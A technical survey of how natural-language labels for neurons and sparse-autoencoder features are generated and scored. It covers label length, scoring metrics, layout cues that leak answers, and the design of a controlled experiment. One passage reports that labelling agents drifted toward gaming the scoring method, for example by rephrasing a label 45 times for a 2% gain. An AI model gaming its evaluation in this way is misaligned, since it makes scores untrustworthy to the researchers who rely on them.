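Meng and colleagues also give their explainer only the decoder entry, but train it to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia. They found that most of these labels were unsuitable. In a random sample of 200 features, 155 had no coherent pattern in the passages that activated them most strongly, and only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label.

They therefore had a language model filter the labels. The model rated how consistent the passages were and how specific the label was, each from 1 to 5, and checked which passages the label matched. A vague label such as "important words" gets a low rating for specificity, and so does a list of unrelated meanings, even if every passage matches something on the list. A label qualified for training only if it scored at least 4 on both scales and matched at least 87.5% of the passages.

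The filter removes the features whose labels most need an "or". A feature that fires on weekdays and fish would fail on consistency, and its accurate label would fail on specificity. The explainer therefore learns almost entirely from features that one idea can describe, and has little opportunity to learn when an "or" is necessary. Long labels can still pass the filter if their details describe a single pattern. Because the explainer is trained to predict each word of Neuronpedia's label, it also learns how long those labels usually are.

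Meng and colleagues measure success by reference agreement, the share of new labels that a judge model marks as matching Neuronpedia's. A label can count as a match even if it is broader or narrower than the reference. If the reference is "names of weekdays, in announcements of meetings", "names of weekdays" counts as a match, so the explainer can leave out a narrowing clause without lowering reference agreement.

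This also limits what their test of a prompt asking for specific labels can show. When they added the instruction "Answer with a specific label", agreement fell from 52.3% to 52.2% on one test set, from 80.5% to 78.0% on another and from 56.1% to 54.9% on a third. The judge would have accepted both more and less specific labels. The researchers also trained the explainer with the new prompt but kept the same target labels, so training did not push it to write different ones.

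In the eight printed comparisons, the paper's labels average 2 words and Neuronpedia's average 4.4. Some of the shorter labels are probably better. One feature's strongest activation always falls on the word "forever", which the paper labels "forever" and Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". A scorer given the longer label might accept passages about permanent things that never use the word. But another feature responds to "utmost" before nouns such as "respect", "care" and "precision", and the paper labels it "utmost importance". Neuronpedia's label, "utmost care, respect, or seriousness", is three words longer and covers more of the true cases. A scorer would probably do better with "the word 'utmost'" than with either label.

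## Experiments that revise, combine or divide labels

Some researchers add content to labels by showing the explainer new evidence and having it rewrite its label, by joining two descriptions into one, or by writing several labels for the same feature. If the score then rises, the cause may be the extra words, the better evidence, or picking the best of several attempts.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several labels can raise the score substantially, even if none of them adds information. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning, simulation scores on Pythia-160M varied between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If that variation is roughly normal, the best of five wordings would score about 0.14 above the average.

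### Logical formulas of growing length

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas as labels and measured how scores change with the length of the formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image model trained to recognize scenes. Their formulas join concepts with OR, AND and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and a formula's length is the number of concepts in it. The concepts come from a list of 1,105, and the data set marks the pixels where each one appears.

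The score is the intersection over union (IoU), computed over pixels. A neuron counts as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The score doesn't count true negatives, so it penalizes a label that is too broad about as much as one that is too narrow. A search program starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with another concept, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

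The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and formulas longer than that added little. One neuron had the single-concept label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten, using a formula that lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings. On average, the second and third concepts therefore added about 0.035 each, and the next seven about 0.007 each.

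A little algebra shows why the lists grow so easily. Suppose that an extra concept joined with OR brings in $a$ pixels where the neuron is active and $b$ pixels where it is not. The IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{a}{b} > \text{IoU}$$

When a label's IoU is 0.05, adding an alternative raises it even if the alternative brings in 19 wrong pixels for every right one. Exclusions face a much stricter condition, since at the same IoU they must remove more than 20 wrong pixels for each right one they lose. This may partly explain why exclusions were rare. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 were polysemantic. Only 10 of the 88 had formulas of the type "one concept but not another".

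The images and activations are the same at every formula length, so the rise in score comes from the added concepts. But the search picks each concept from more than a thousand candidates, using the same score that the paper reports. The score could also hardly have fallen, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still return a shorter formula. Running the search on a neuron after shuffling its activations between images would show how much of the gain is chance, since those formulas could be just as long.

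*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* points out that the search can also miss the best formula.

That paper (2025) replaces the search method with one that is guaranteed to find the optimum. The value of 0.059 for a single concept is exact because a program can try all 1,105 concepts, while 0.099 is a lower limit on what ten concepts could achieve.

Formula length also depends on the vocabulary. One neuron detects vertical rails, but the concept list doesn't include them, so the search produced "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". An explainer writing ordinary English could say "vertical rails". Mu and Andreas describe the bullring neuron as a detector of sports fields, except football fields, which summarizes most of a ten-concept formula in a few words.

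They repeated the experiment on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts were mostly single words and parts of speech, and scores were still rising when formulas grew past 30 concepts. A high score did not always mean a good description. Of the four example neurons they show, the one with the highest IoU, 0.586, has a formula that requires little more than a noun in the first sentence, and they mark that neuron as unclear. Nearly every sentence has a noun, so the neuron probably fires on most inputs, and almost any broad formula would overlap with it.

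All the image formulas describe only a neuron's strongest activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a neuron's activations into ranges and look for a formula for each range. A fuller description therefore needs several formulas as well as longer ones.

### Revising labels against new evidence

A program can't try every possible addition to a label written in ordinary language, so the explainer needs some reason to change a clause. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its label, then revised the label based on the neuron's activations on them. Scores rose, but the explainer had both new evidence and a second attempt. A revision may also add or remove clauses, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of length.

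In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) present a method that revises labels. They argue that automatic labels are too broad and ignore polysemantic features. A method that fixes both problems must be able to lengthen a label in opposite ways, by adding a clause that narrows it or one that broadens it with an alternative.

The method uses similarity to find close negatives, which can show that a broad label is wrong when random text would not. The label is a set of separate components instead of a single sentence, and the explainer refines it over several rounds organized as a tree.

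An invented feature shows why these parts belong together. It fires on "bank" when the word means the side of a river, and also on the names of weekdays. Half of its positives are of each type. The random negatives contain neither kind of word, and in the harder test half of the negatives are about financial banks. Balanced accuracy would then be:

| Label | Random negatives | Half of the negatives close |
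|---|---|---|
| "the word 'bank'" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "'bank', for the side of a river" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "the word 'bank'; names of weekdays" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "'bank', for the side of a river; names of weekdays" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the added alternative raises the score when the negatives are random, but with close negatives both additions raise it, and the label needs both to reach 1. Separate components also show which words belong together. In the single sentence "the word 'bank' or names of weekdays, near a river", a scorer might apply "near a river" to the weekdays too.

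Ma and colleagues report that both the component format and the tree-based explainer improved label quality, and that their close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. The tree-based explainer gathers new evidence and, if it keeps several branches open, can choose between candidate labels. The component format changes how a label is arranged and probably how long it is. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could rewrite each finished label as one sentence with the same content and about the same number of words, and compare it with the best of an equal number of single-sentence attempts. An explainer that has used close negatives also has an advantage in a test that uses them, whatever the length of its labels.

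Other groups use an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, to revise labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write several explanations for each feature, design tests for them and refine them over repeated rounds. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne) works similarly. For one feature that seemed to respond to "video", it wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature concerns recorded evidence.

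An explainer can't justify a narrowing clause like that from activating passages alone. Although the agent had more evidence, its labels were typically shorter than delphi's, which tend to list tokens. The agent's labels also scored about two points lower on average on the 27 features compared earlier, but that is too few features to settle a two-point difference.

In several runs, the agent reached a correct label partway through and then refined it into a worse one. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories and then spent 45 attempts rephrasing the label to gain 2%. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and delphi because it chose between labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method.

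Their results by type of feature suggest how much there is to gain by choosing. They grouped the 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the single most common token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Delphi | Agent | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
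| Under 10% | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 76.7% |

Weighted by the number of features, the best scores average about 85.5%, which is 1.7 percentage points higher than delphi's. For the most diffuse features, the difference is only half a point. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the score, since many have no clean description that fits in a sentence. Alternatively, all the labels they compared may have missed the same thing.

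### Joining descriptions of inputs and outputs

Certain text activates a feature, and the feature in turn affects what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about competition in business and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the activating text and the effect point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

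GPT-4o mini wrote a separate label from each of three kinds of data. The first was the usual set of passages that strongly activate the feature. The second was a projection of the feature onto the vocabulary of the model being studied, which gives the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. The third was a record of which tokens became more or less likely when the feature was artificially strengthened.

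They then combined the sources in two ways. For a "raw" combination, the explainer receives all the data and writes one new label. A "concatenated" combination joins the finished labels end to end. Because it keeps every word of its parts, it comes close to testing the effect of added text alone.

Their two tests differ from the three common ones. In the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model reads three sets of texts, one written with the feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened. It then picks the set that matches the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

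For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the input test gave these results, with margins of error between 1.2 and 1.8 points:

| Label written from | Labels that passed |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 85.6% |
| Activating passages, best of several candidates | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
| Tokens changed by strengthening the neuron | 74.0% |
| All three sources, as one new label | 86.2% |
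| All three sources, as labels pasted together | 84.9% |

Adding two more labels to the one based on activating passages barely changed the score. The extra text gave information about the neuron's effects, which this test doesn't measure. Choosing between candidate labels raised the score by 4.2 points, far more than either combination did. The chosen labels came from Choi and colleagues, who had also trained their explainer and given it more passages, so those differences may explain part of the gain.

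Combining sources helped much more on the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. For features in the residual stream, the model's main channel between layers, labels from activating passages passed the input test about 57% of the time, compared with 66.9% for labels from a raw combination of those passages and the vocabulary projection. Across the Gemma features, combinations beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Better evidence is the most likely cause, because the raw combination gave the explainer information it otherwise lacked. The labels may also have been longer, and length was not matched between versions.

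The difference between the two models may come partly from the test. Most SAE features are exactly zero on most text, so both averages are usually zero for a useless label, and it fails. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so even a useless label would pass about half the time, which leaves less room for improvement.

The input test also favors lists. Suppose each of three labels has an independent 50% chance of being right, and a right label always yields a sentence that activates the feature. One label alone passes half the time. If the three are joined and the model writes at least one sentence for each, the joined label passes 87.5% of the time, because a single activating sentence is enough to lift the average above zero. Detection would penalize the joined label whenever its wrong parts matched a negative example.

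A broad label, however, can fail a test that uses texts written from the label. He et al. found that texts written from a label about web development instructions never activated the feature, while texts written from a label that named the programming language Dart and some of its objects produced very high activations. The broader label might still have scored well in detection.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the raw combination usually did better on the input test and the concatenated one on the output test. They suggest that a long, informative label helps a model write at least one sentence that activates the feature, while a concise label is easier for the judge to match to a set of texts. This would explain the pattern only if the raw labels were longer. But a concatenated label is three labels pasted together, which would normally be longer than the one new label in the raw combination,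 so word counts are needed to support the explanation.

They also had a language model summarize the separate labels into one coherent text, and these summaries did worse on every measure. A summary is normally shorter than the text it replaces, so this is some evidence for keeping the longer text. The worse results could also have occurred because the summaries dropped specific details or merged two claims into a vaguer one.

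What the extra text adds varies from feature to feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels from activating passages with those from the vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share | Likely effect of joining them |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Mostly repeats the claim |
| Different aspects that form a fuller description together | 23% | Adds a condition or an effect |
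| The projection gives a broader concept | 23% | Widens the label |
| No clear relation | 13% | Adds a separate claim |

The last column is an inference from their categories. A scorer given two labels pasted together also has to interpret how they combine. For the business and war feature, it could look for text about either topic or only text about both. The first reading is right for predicting where the feature fires, but the second is closer to the feature's effect on the model's output.

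Turning tokens into prose can lose information too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 "dead" SAE features, which had never fired on the data used to label them, and succeeded with 576. Sentences that a language model wrote from the labels activated 12% of the 576. A start-of-text marker followed by one token from the projection or the strengthening experiment activated 73%. They tried nearly ten times as many token sequences as sentences, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, an exact token in a label may be more useful than a longer description of its meaning.

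### Several labels for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature five separate labels instead of one label with several clauses. The method collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activation range and clusters them by meaning into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a short label for each group from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

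One neuron in GPT-2 XL had the single label "quantities", and OpenAI had listed it as possibly responding to only one concept. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. If all of these are right, the single label left out other things the neuron responds to.

The method always forms five groups, even for a feature with one pattern. To account for this, it measures how similar the five labels are in meaning and treats the feature as polysemantic if they differ widely. But it clusters whole excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long, by meaning. A neuron that fires on "don't stop" could therefore get one label about songs and another about sport. Each label would wrongly narrow the feature to one topic, since the trigger is the same in both.

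A language model writes texts that fit a label, and a program scores the label by computing an AUC from the feature's activations on these texts and on ordinary text. Five labels give five AUCs, and the paper reports their average and the highest one.

As a check, the researchers swapped the labels of GPT-2 XL neurons for labels drawn at random from other neurons in the model. They also ran the method on groups of unrelated sentences:

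| Labels | Highest of five AUCs | Average of five AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The labels taken from other neurons serve as a length-matched control, though the researchers probably didn't intend this. The same explainer wrote them using the same prompt, so on average they are as long as the real labels, and each neuron still has five. Their average AUC has a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.57, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing, so words without the right content added essentially nothing to the score in this test.

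Having five attempts raised the top score even when the labels belonged to other neurons, with the highest of five AUCs 0.13 above the average. A method that writes one label doesn't have this advantage, so if PRISM's highest score beats it by about 0.13 or less, the extra attempts might explain the whole lead. The paper reports that PRISM describes features more accurately than earlier methods, but a fair comparison would use the average of PRISM's five scores or let the other method write five labels too.

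Neither the highest AUC nor the average measures whether the five labels cover the feature. For example, a feature that fires on weekdays and fish might have two labels about weekdays with AUCs of 0.95 each, one about fish with 0.90, and two false ones with 0.50 each. The highest AUC is 0.95 and the average is 0.76. Deleting the false labels leaves the highest unchanged and raises the average to 0.93, as it should. Deleting the fish label as well raises the average to 0.95, although the remaining labels miss one of the feature's two patterns. Joining the labels with "or" and running detection on the result would penalize the missing pattern, and would also test whether a scorer can apply a label with that many parts.

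## Whether scores respond to what a label says

More detail in a label can change its score only if the scorer's answers depend on the label. If the test passages reveal the answers without the label, a vague label and a precise one will get similar scores, so an experiment on label length will show little effect even if the precise label is much better. Chen looked for such clues in the test data of four public pipelines and found them in three.

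### Answers in the layout of the passages

Neuronpedia stores the fuzzing runs behind many of its scores. Chen drew 500 features at random from an SAE for GPT-2 small and analyzed 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token of a passage is marked, ignoring both the label and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these runs, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models.

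The rule works because of how the software cuts and marks the passages. Each activating passage is 17 tokens long and centered on the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. In the negatives it marks tokens at random, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall on the same few positions in every negative of a run. Those positions almost never include the ninth.

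Neuronpedia did not save the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the public code and had to infer which version the site had used. The stored activations determine the marks on activating passages, but the positions of the marks in negative passages depend on that inference. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. Another rule uses only the number of marks, so it does not depend on their positions. Every negative passage in a run has the same number of marks, and answering "no" to passages with exactly that number scores 0.969.

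The current version of delphi cuts its passages differently but has a similar flaw. It marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked gives a score of 0.978. In detection, the scorer sees no marks, so it can't use these rules.

Simulation has a different weakness, because its test sets mix strongly activating passages with random ones. A scorer can get a fair correlation by predicting which passages are active, even if it can't tell which tokens are. Chen separates the two skills with an identity that can be written as follows:

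$$r = \sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\;W + \sqrt{uv}\;B$$

Here $W$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and $B$ is the correlation between the passage averages. The share of variance between passages is $u$ for the true activations and $v$ for the predictions. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's project, a predictor that gave every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160.

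Adding a clause such as "at the word 'stop'" to a label mainly affects the term with $W$, while adding a clause about the topic of the text mainly affects the term with $B$. Reporting both terms would show which kind of detail had raised a score.

### Whether scorers use these cues

Whether the middle token is marked can give away the answer, but this matters only if the scorer uses it. For the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, Chen found 16 passages per scorer where this clue pointed to the wrong answer. The three language models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked middle token and rejected all five negatives with a marked one. These results show no sign that the models relied on the clue, but 16 passages is a very small sample.

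It is harder to tell whether language models used the number of marks. They tended to score higher on the features where the counting rule did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but these features may simply have sharper patterns.

Chen also tested whether the layout changes which features score highest. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answer options instead of writing text. Its simulation scores ranked 49 features similarly on the stored passages and on ordinary web text, with a rank correlation of 0.732, so the test did not show that the layout changed the ranking. When Chen ran the same test on artificial scores, it detected a problem only when the layout contributed at least 60% of the mix, so it could have missed a smaller distortion.

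The main risk in comparing short and long labels is that cues hide a real difference between them. Suppose a scorer relies on cues for 60% of passages and on the label for the other 40%. If adding a clause to the label would raise balanced accuracy by 0.10 without the cues, it would raise it by only 0.04 with them.

### Wrong labels as a control

A simple check is to give the scorer another feature's label. Chen did this on 64-token passages of web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. Each feature had five activating passages and five random ones. Jev's average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.29 of the score with the right labels came from telling tokens apart within a passage.

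Other tests gave similar results:

| Scorer and test | Right label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation on web text | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation on web text | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation on OpenAI's 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection on Neuronpedia's passages | 0.803 | 0.504 |

As with the swapped labels in the PRISM experiment, the average label length stays the same but the scores fall almost to chance (0 in simulation and 0.5 in detection).

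However, a shuffled label is usually about an entirely different subject, so the control can't show whether the scorer uses the finer details. For example, a scorer that ignored everything after the comma in "the word 'stop', after a negated verb" would still do much better with that label than with one about weekdays. To test whether the scorer uses the added clause, a researcher would have to keep "the word 'stop'" and swap only the clause, perhaps for "in song titles".

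The control matters more when the scorer has been trained on similar test data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, but the same model trained without labels scored 0.438. The labels added less than 0.09, which leaves little room for a better label to score higher. On ordinary web text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193.

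### Choosing between labels on a few passages

Many features on Neuronpedia have more than one label, so the labels can be compared on the same passages. Chen had Jev score all 105 labels for the 49 features, most of which had two, once on the stored passages and once on web text. The same label scored highest on both sets for 36 features, or 73%, compared with the 48% expected by chance.

The winner changed for a quarter of features, but noise can explain this without any effect from the type of passage. When Chen split each set at random into halves, the best label differed between halves 25% of the time in one set and 31% in the other. It differed about as often, 29% of the time, between halves taken from different sets. Chen concludes that the scorer can't reliably rank labels with only ten web passages per feature.

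Comparing a short and a long label for the same feature would run into the same problem. Suppose the long label is right and the short one wrong on 10% of passages, the reverse is true on 5%, and both lead to the same answer on the rest. The long label's true advantage is then 0.05. On a detection test the size of the one van der Ben and colleagues used, with ten activating passages and ten others, the long label would score higher only 61% of the time, tie 21% of the time and score lower 18% of the time.

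With 20 passages, the standard error of the difference for one feature would be about 0.09, nearly twice the long label's advantage of 0.05. One such example is therefore very weak evidence that the long label is better. Averaging over 49 features would reduce the standard error to about 0.012 if the long label had the same advantage on every feature. A study of this size could show that longer labels help on average, but not which features they help.

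Zhang and Wang note that it is difficult to show statistically significant differences between SAE designs using automated interpretability scores.

### Metrics that notice both kinds of error

Even if a scorer applies every word of a label correctly, whether the score reflects those words also depends on the metric. Oikarinen and colleagues applied their tests of too narrow and too broad labels to 18 metrics. A metric passed if its value fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that fire at different rates. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision at every level of recall.

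They also tested how well each metric separates right labels from wrong ones for neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. The last column gives the results, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.

| Metric | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when it was too broad | Right labels ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
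| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half of the inputs strongly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy does almost as well as F1 in the last column, although it often misses excess breadth. Most of the wrong labels in that test were probably about another subject, which balanced accuracy can detect. As with shuffled labels, a metric can do well on this test and still be a poor guide to whether a label needs another clause.

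Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests doesn't prove a metric is good. Cosine similarity passes both, but it almost completely lost its ability to identify the right labels when they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons. Pearson correlation doesn't change when a constant is added, so it is the safer choice.

Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 would not fix a test that has few negatives. Suppose that a feature is active in 1 of 10,000 passages and the scorer finds every case, and a researcher uses 100 random negatives to estimate the label's precision on ordinary text. If the scorer accepts none of them, the estimate is 100%. If it accepts just one, the estimated false positive rate is 1%, and precision drops to

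$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

No value between 1% and 100% is possible. To measure precision with a reasonable number of passages, the researcher has to find text that fits the label and check whether the feature fires on it.

A language model can write such text, but Oikarinen and colleagues show that scores based only on generated text favor labels that are too specific. They suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining the two into an F1 score.

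### High-scoring labels that failed a stricter test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already measured both precision and recall in 2023. It tested 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. Precision was the share of these that activated the neuron. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label.

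Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels did contain information, but they were far less accurate than their simulation scores suggested. The label "days of the week" was both too broad and too narrow for its neuron, which fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All of these labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range, so this result doesn't mean that simulation scores are useless in general. The recall test counted any activation above zero, so it penalized labels for leaving out weak activity that the simulation test hardly measured.

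Like the broad "stop" label, an inaccurate label can get a high simulation score because random passages rarely contain the text that would show it is too broad. In the paper's example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the test's five random passages will contain it.

Some labels in the project had extra words that made them harder to interpret. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it also fires on question marks and other sentence-ending punctuation, with periods as the main example. "Only periods that end a sentence" would be shorter and less ambiguous. More than 30% of the project's labels contained the phrase "related to", which is also vague. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover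 pizza toppings or all Italian food. With labels like these, adding a clause may change the score only because of how the scorer happens to interpret it.

The labels did even worse in a causal test. The researchers chose neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, locations or expressions of time, and replaced their activations with those from another input. For most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as much as replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons. The labeled neurons had a larger effect only for numbers.

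In a more recent case, He and colleagues relabeled a "Hates" feature that Neuronpedia labels as third-person singular verbs. Texts written from Neuronpedia's label did not activate the feature. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label was related but far too broad.

### Measuring a feature without a label

A label may score badly because it describes the feature poorly or because the feature itself is unclear. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measure how clear a feature is without writing a label. A person or a language model sees five passages, four that activate the feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Marks surround the active tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder. The intruder has as many marks as the activating passages have on average, which makes counting marks less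 useful for finding it.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 SAE features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do better on the same features as the researchers, with a correlation of 0.84 between its accuracy and theirs. Its accuracy also correlated with the labels' F1 scores, at 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

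A correlation of 0.74 means that fuzzing scores share over half of their variance with a measure that involves no label. Much of the difference in scores between features therefore probably reflects how clear the features are. This supports the earlier suggestion that unclear features lead to both long labels and low scores.

The intruder test could also help find features that need longer labels. If people easily find the intruder but the label scores badly, the passages share something the label leaves out. If people can't find the intruder, more words probably won't help. Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits in a few words. A feature could be easy to recognize from examples and still need a long description.

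However, intruder detection gives little information about where a feature's boundaries lie. The intruder activates other features, but it doesn't have to resemble the four passages that activate this one. For the "don't stop" neuron, a reader could pick out a passage about gardening as the intruder without noticing that the negation matters.

### A test that would isolate length

Extending the three-label comparison suggested earlier to five labels could let length and content vary independently. Suppose a feature fires on names of weekdays, but only in meeting announcements. Two labels, one short and one long, could mention only the weekdays. Two more, also one short and one long, could mention the announcements as well. A fifth label could replace the clause about announcements with a false one of the same length.

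The table shows the balanced accuracy each label would get if the scorer applied it exactly, the random negatives contained no weekday names, and the close negatives contained weekday names in text that is neither an announcement nor a recipe.

| Label | Words | Random negatives | Half of the negatives close |
|---|---|---|---|
| "names of weekdays" | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "words that people use as names for the weekdays in a week" | 12 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
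| "weekday names in meeting announcements" | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "names of weekdays, but only where the text is announcing a meeting" | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "names of weekdays, but only where the text is describing a recipe" | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the 12-word version of either claim scored lower than the short version, that would again suggest that the extra words cause mistakes. The gain from the detail itself is the difference in score between the two true 12-word labels, or between the two short ones. A smaller gain for the long pair would mean that the scorer uses detail less effectively when the label is long. If the recipe label scored about as well as "names of weekdays", the scorer would not be using anything after the comma.

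The same design works for clauses that add an alternative. For a feature that fires on weekdays and fish, the true clause would be "or names of fish" and the false one "or names of tools". The close negatives should include some passages about tools, because otherwise the false clause would not lower the score. Each feature also needs a length-matched control label taken from another feature.

All the labels for a feature should go to the same scorer with the same passages, none of which the explainer has seen. To remove the cues in the layout, Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and giving the negatives marks that follow the same pattern as those in the activating passages. For any rule that uses only the marks, balanced accuracy can't exceed

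$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks in the two groups differ. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they follow the same distribution, in which case no such rule can beat guessing. A simple way to achieve this in fuzzing is to copy the mark positions of a random activating passage onto each negative. Chen derived this method but did not test it.

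When researchers cut new passages, they also have to compute the activations correctly. Chen found that leaving out the start-of-text marker lowered the median correlation with Neuronpedia's activations from 0.98 to 0.08. Without the marker, the first real token received most of the feature's activation, so even a perfect label would have looked wrong.

Scores also vary with the passages drawn and the label's wording, so the comparison should be run on several draws, with several paraphrases of each version of the label. Someone who doesn't know the scores should check that the paraphrases keep the same meaning. The results should include separate hit and correct-rejection rates, balanced accuracy, and a metric that passes both tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Otherwise, a narrowing clause that removes false positives but loses some true cases could appear to have no effect.

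The number of passages needed depends on the size of the effect. If two labels lead to different answers on 15% of passages and one has a true advantage of 0.01, it takes about 6,000 passages for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. The effect of a clause probably differs from feature to feature, so 300 features with 20 passages each would be better than 60 features with 100 each.
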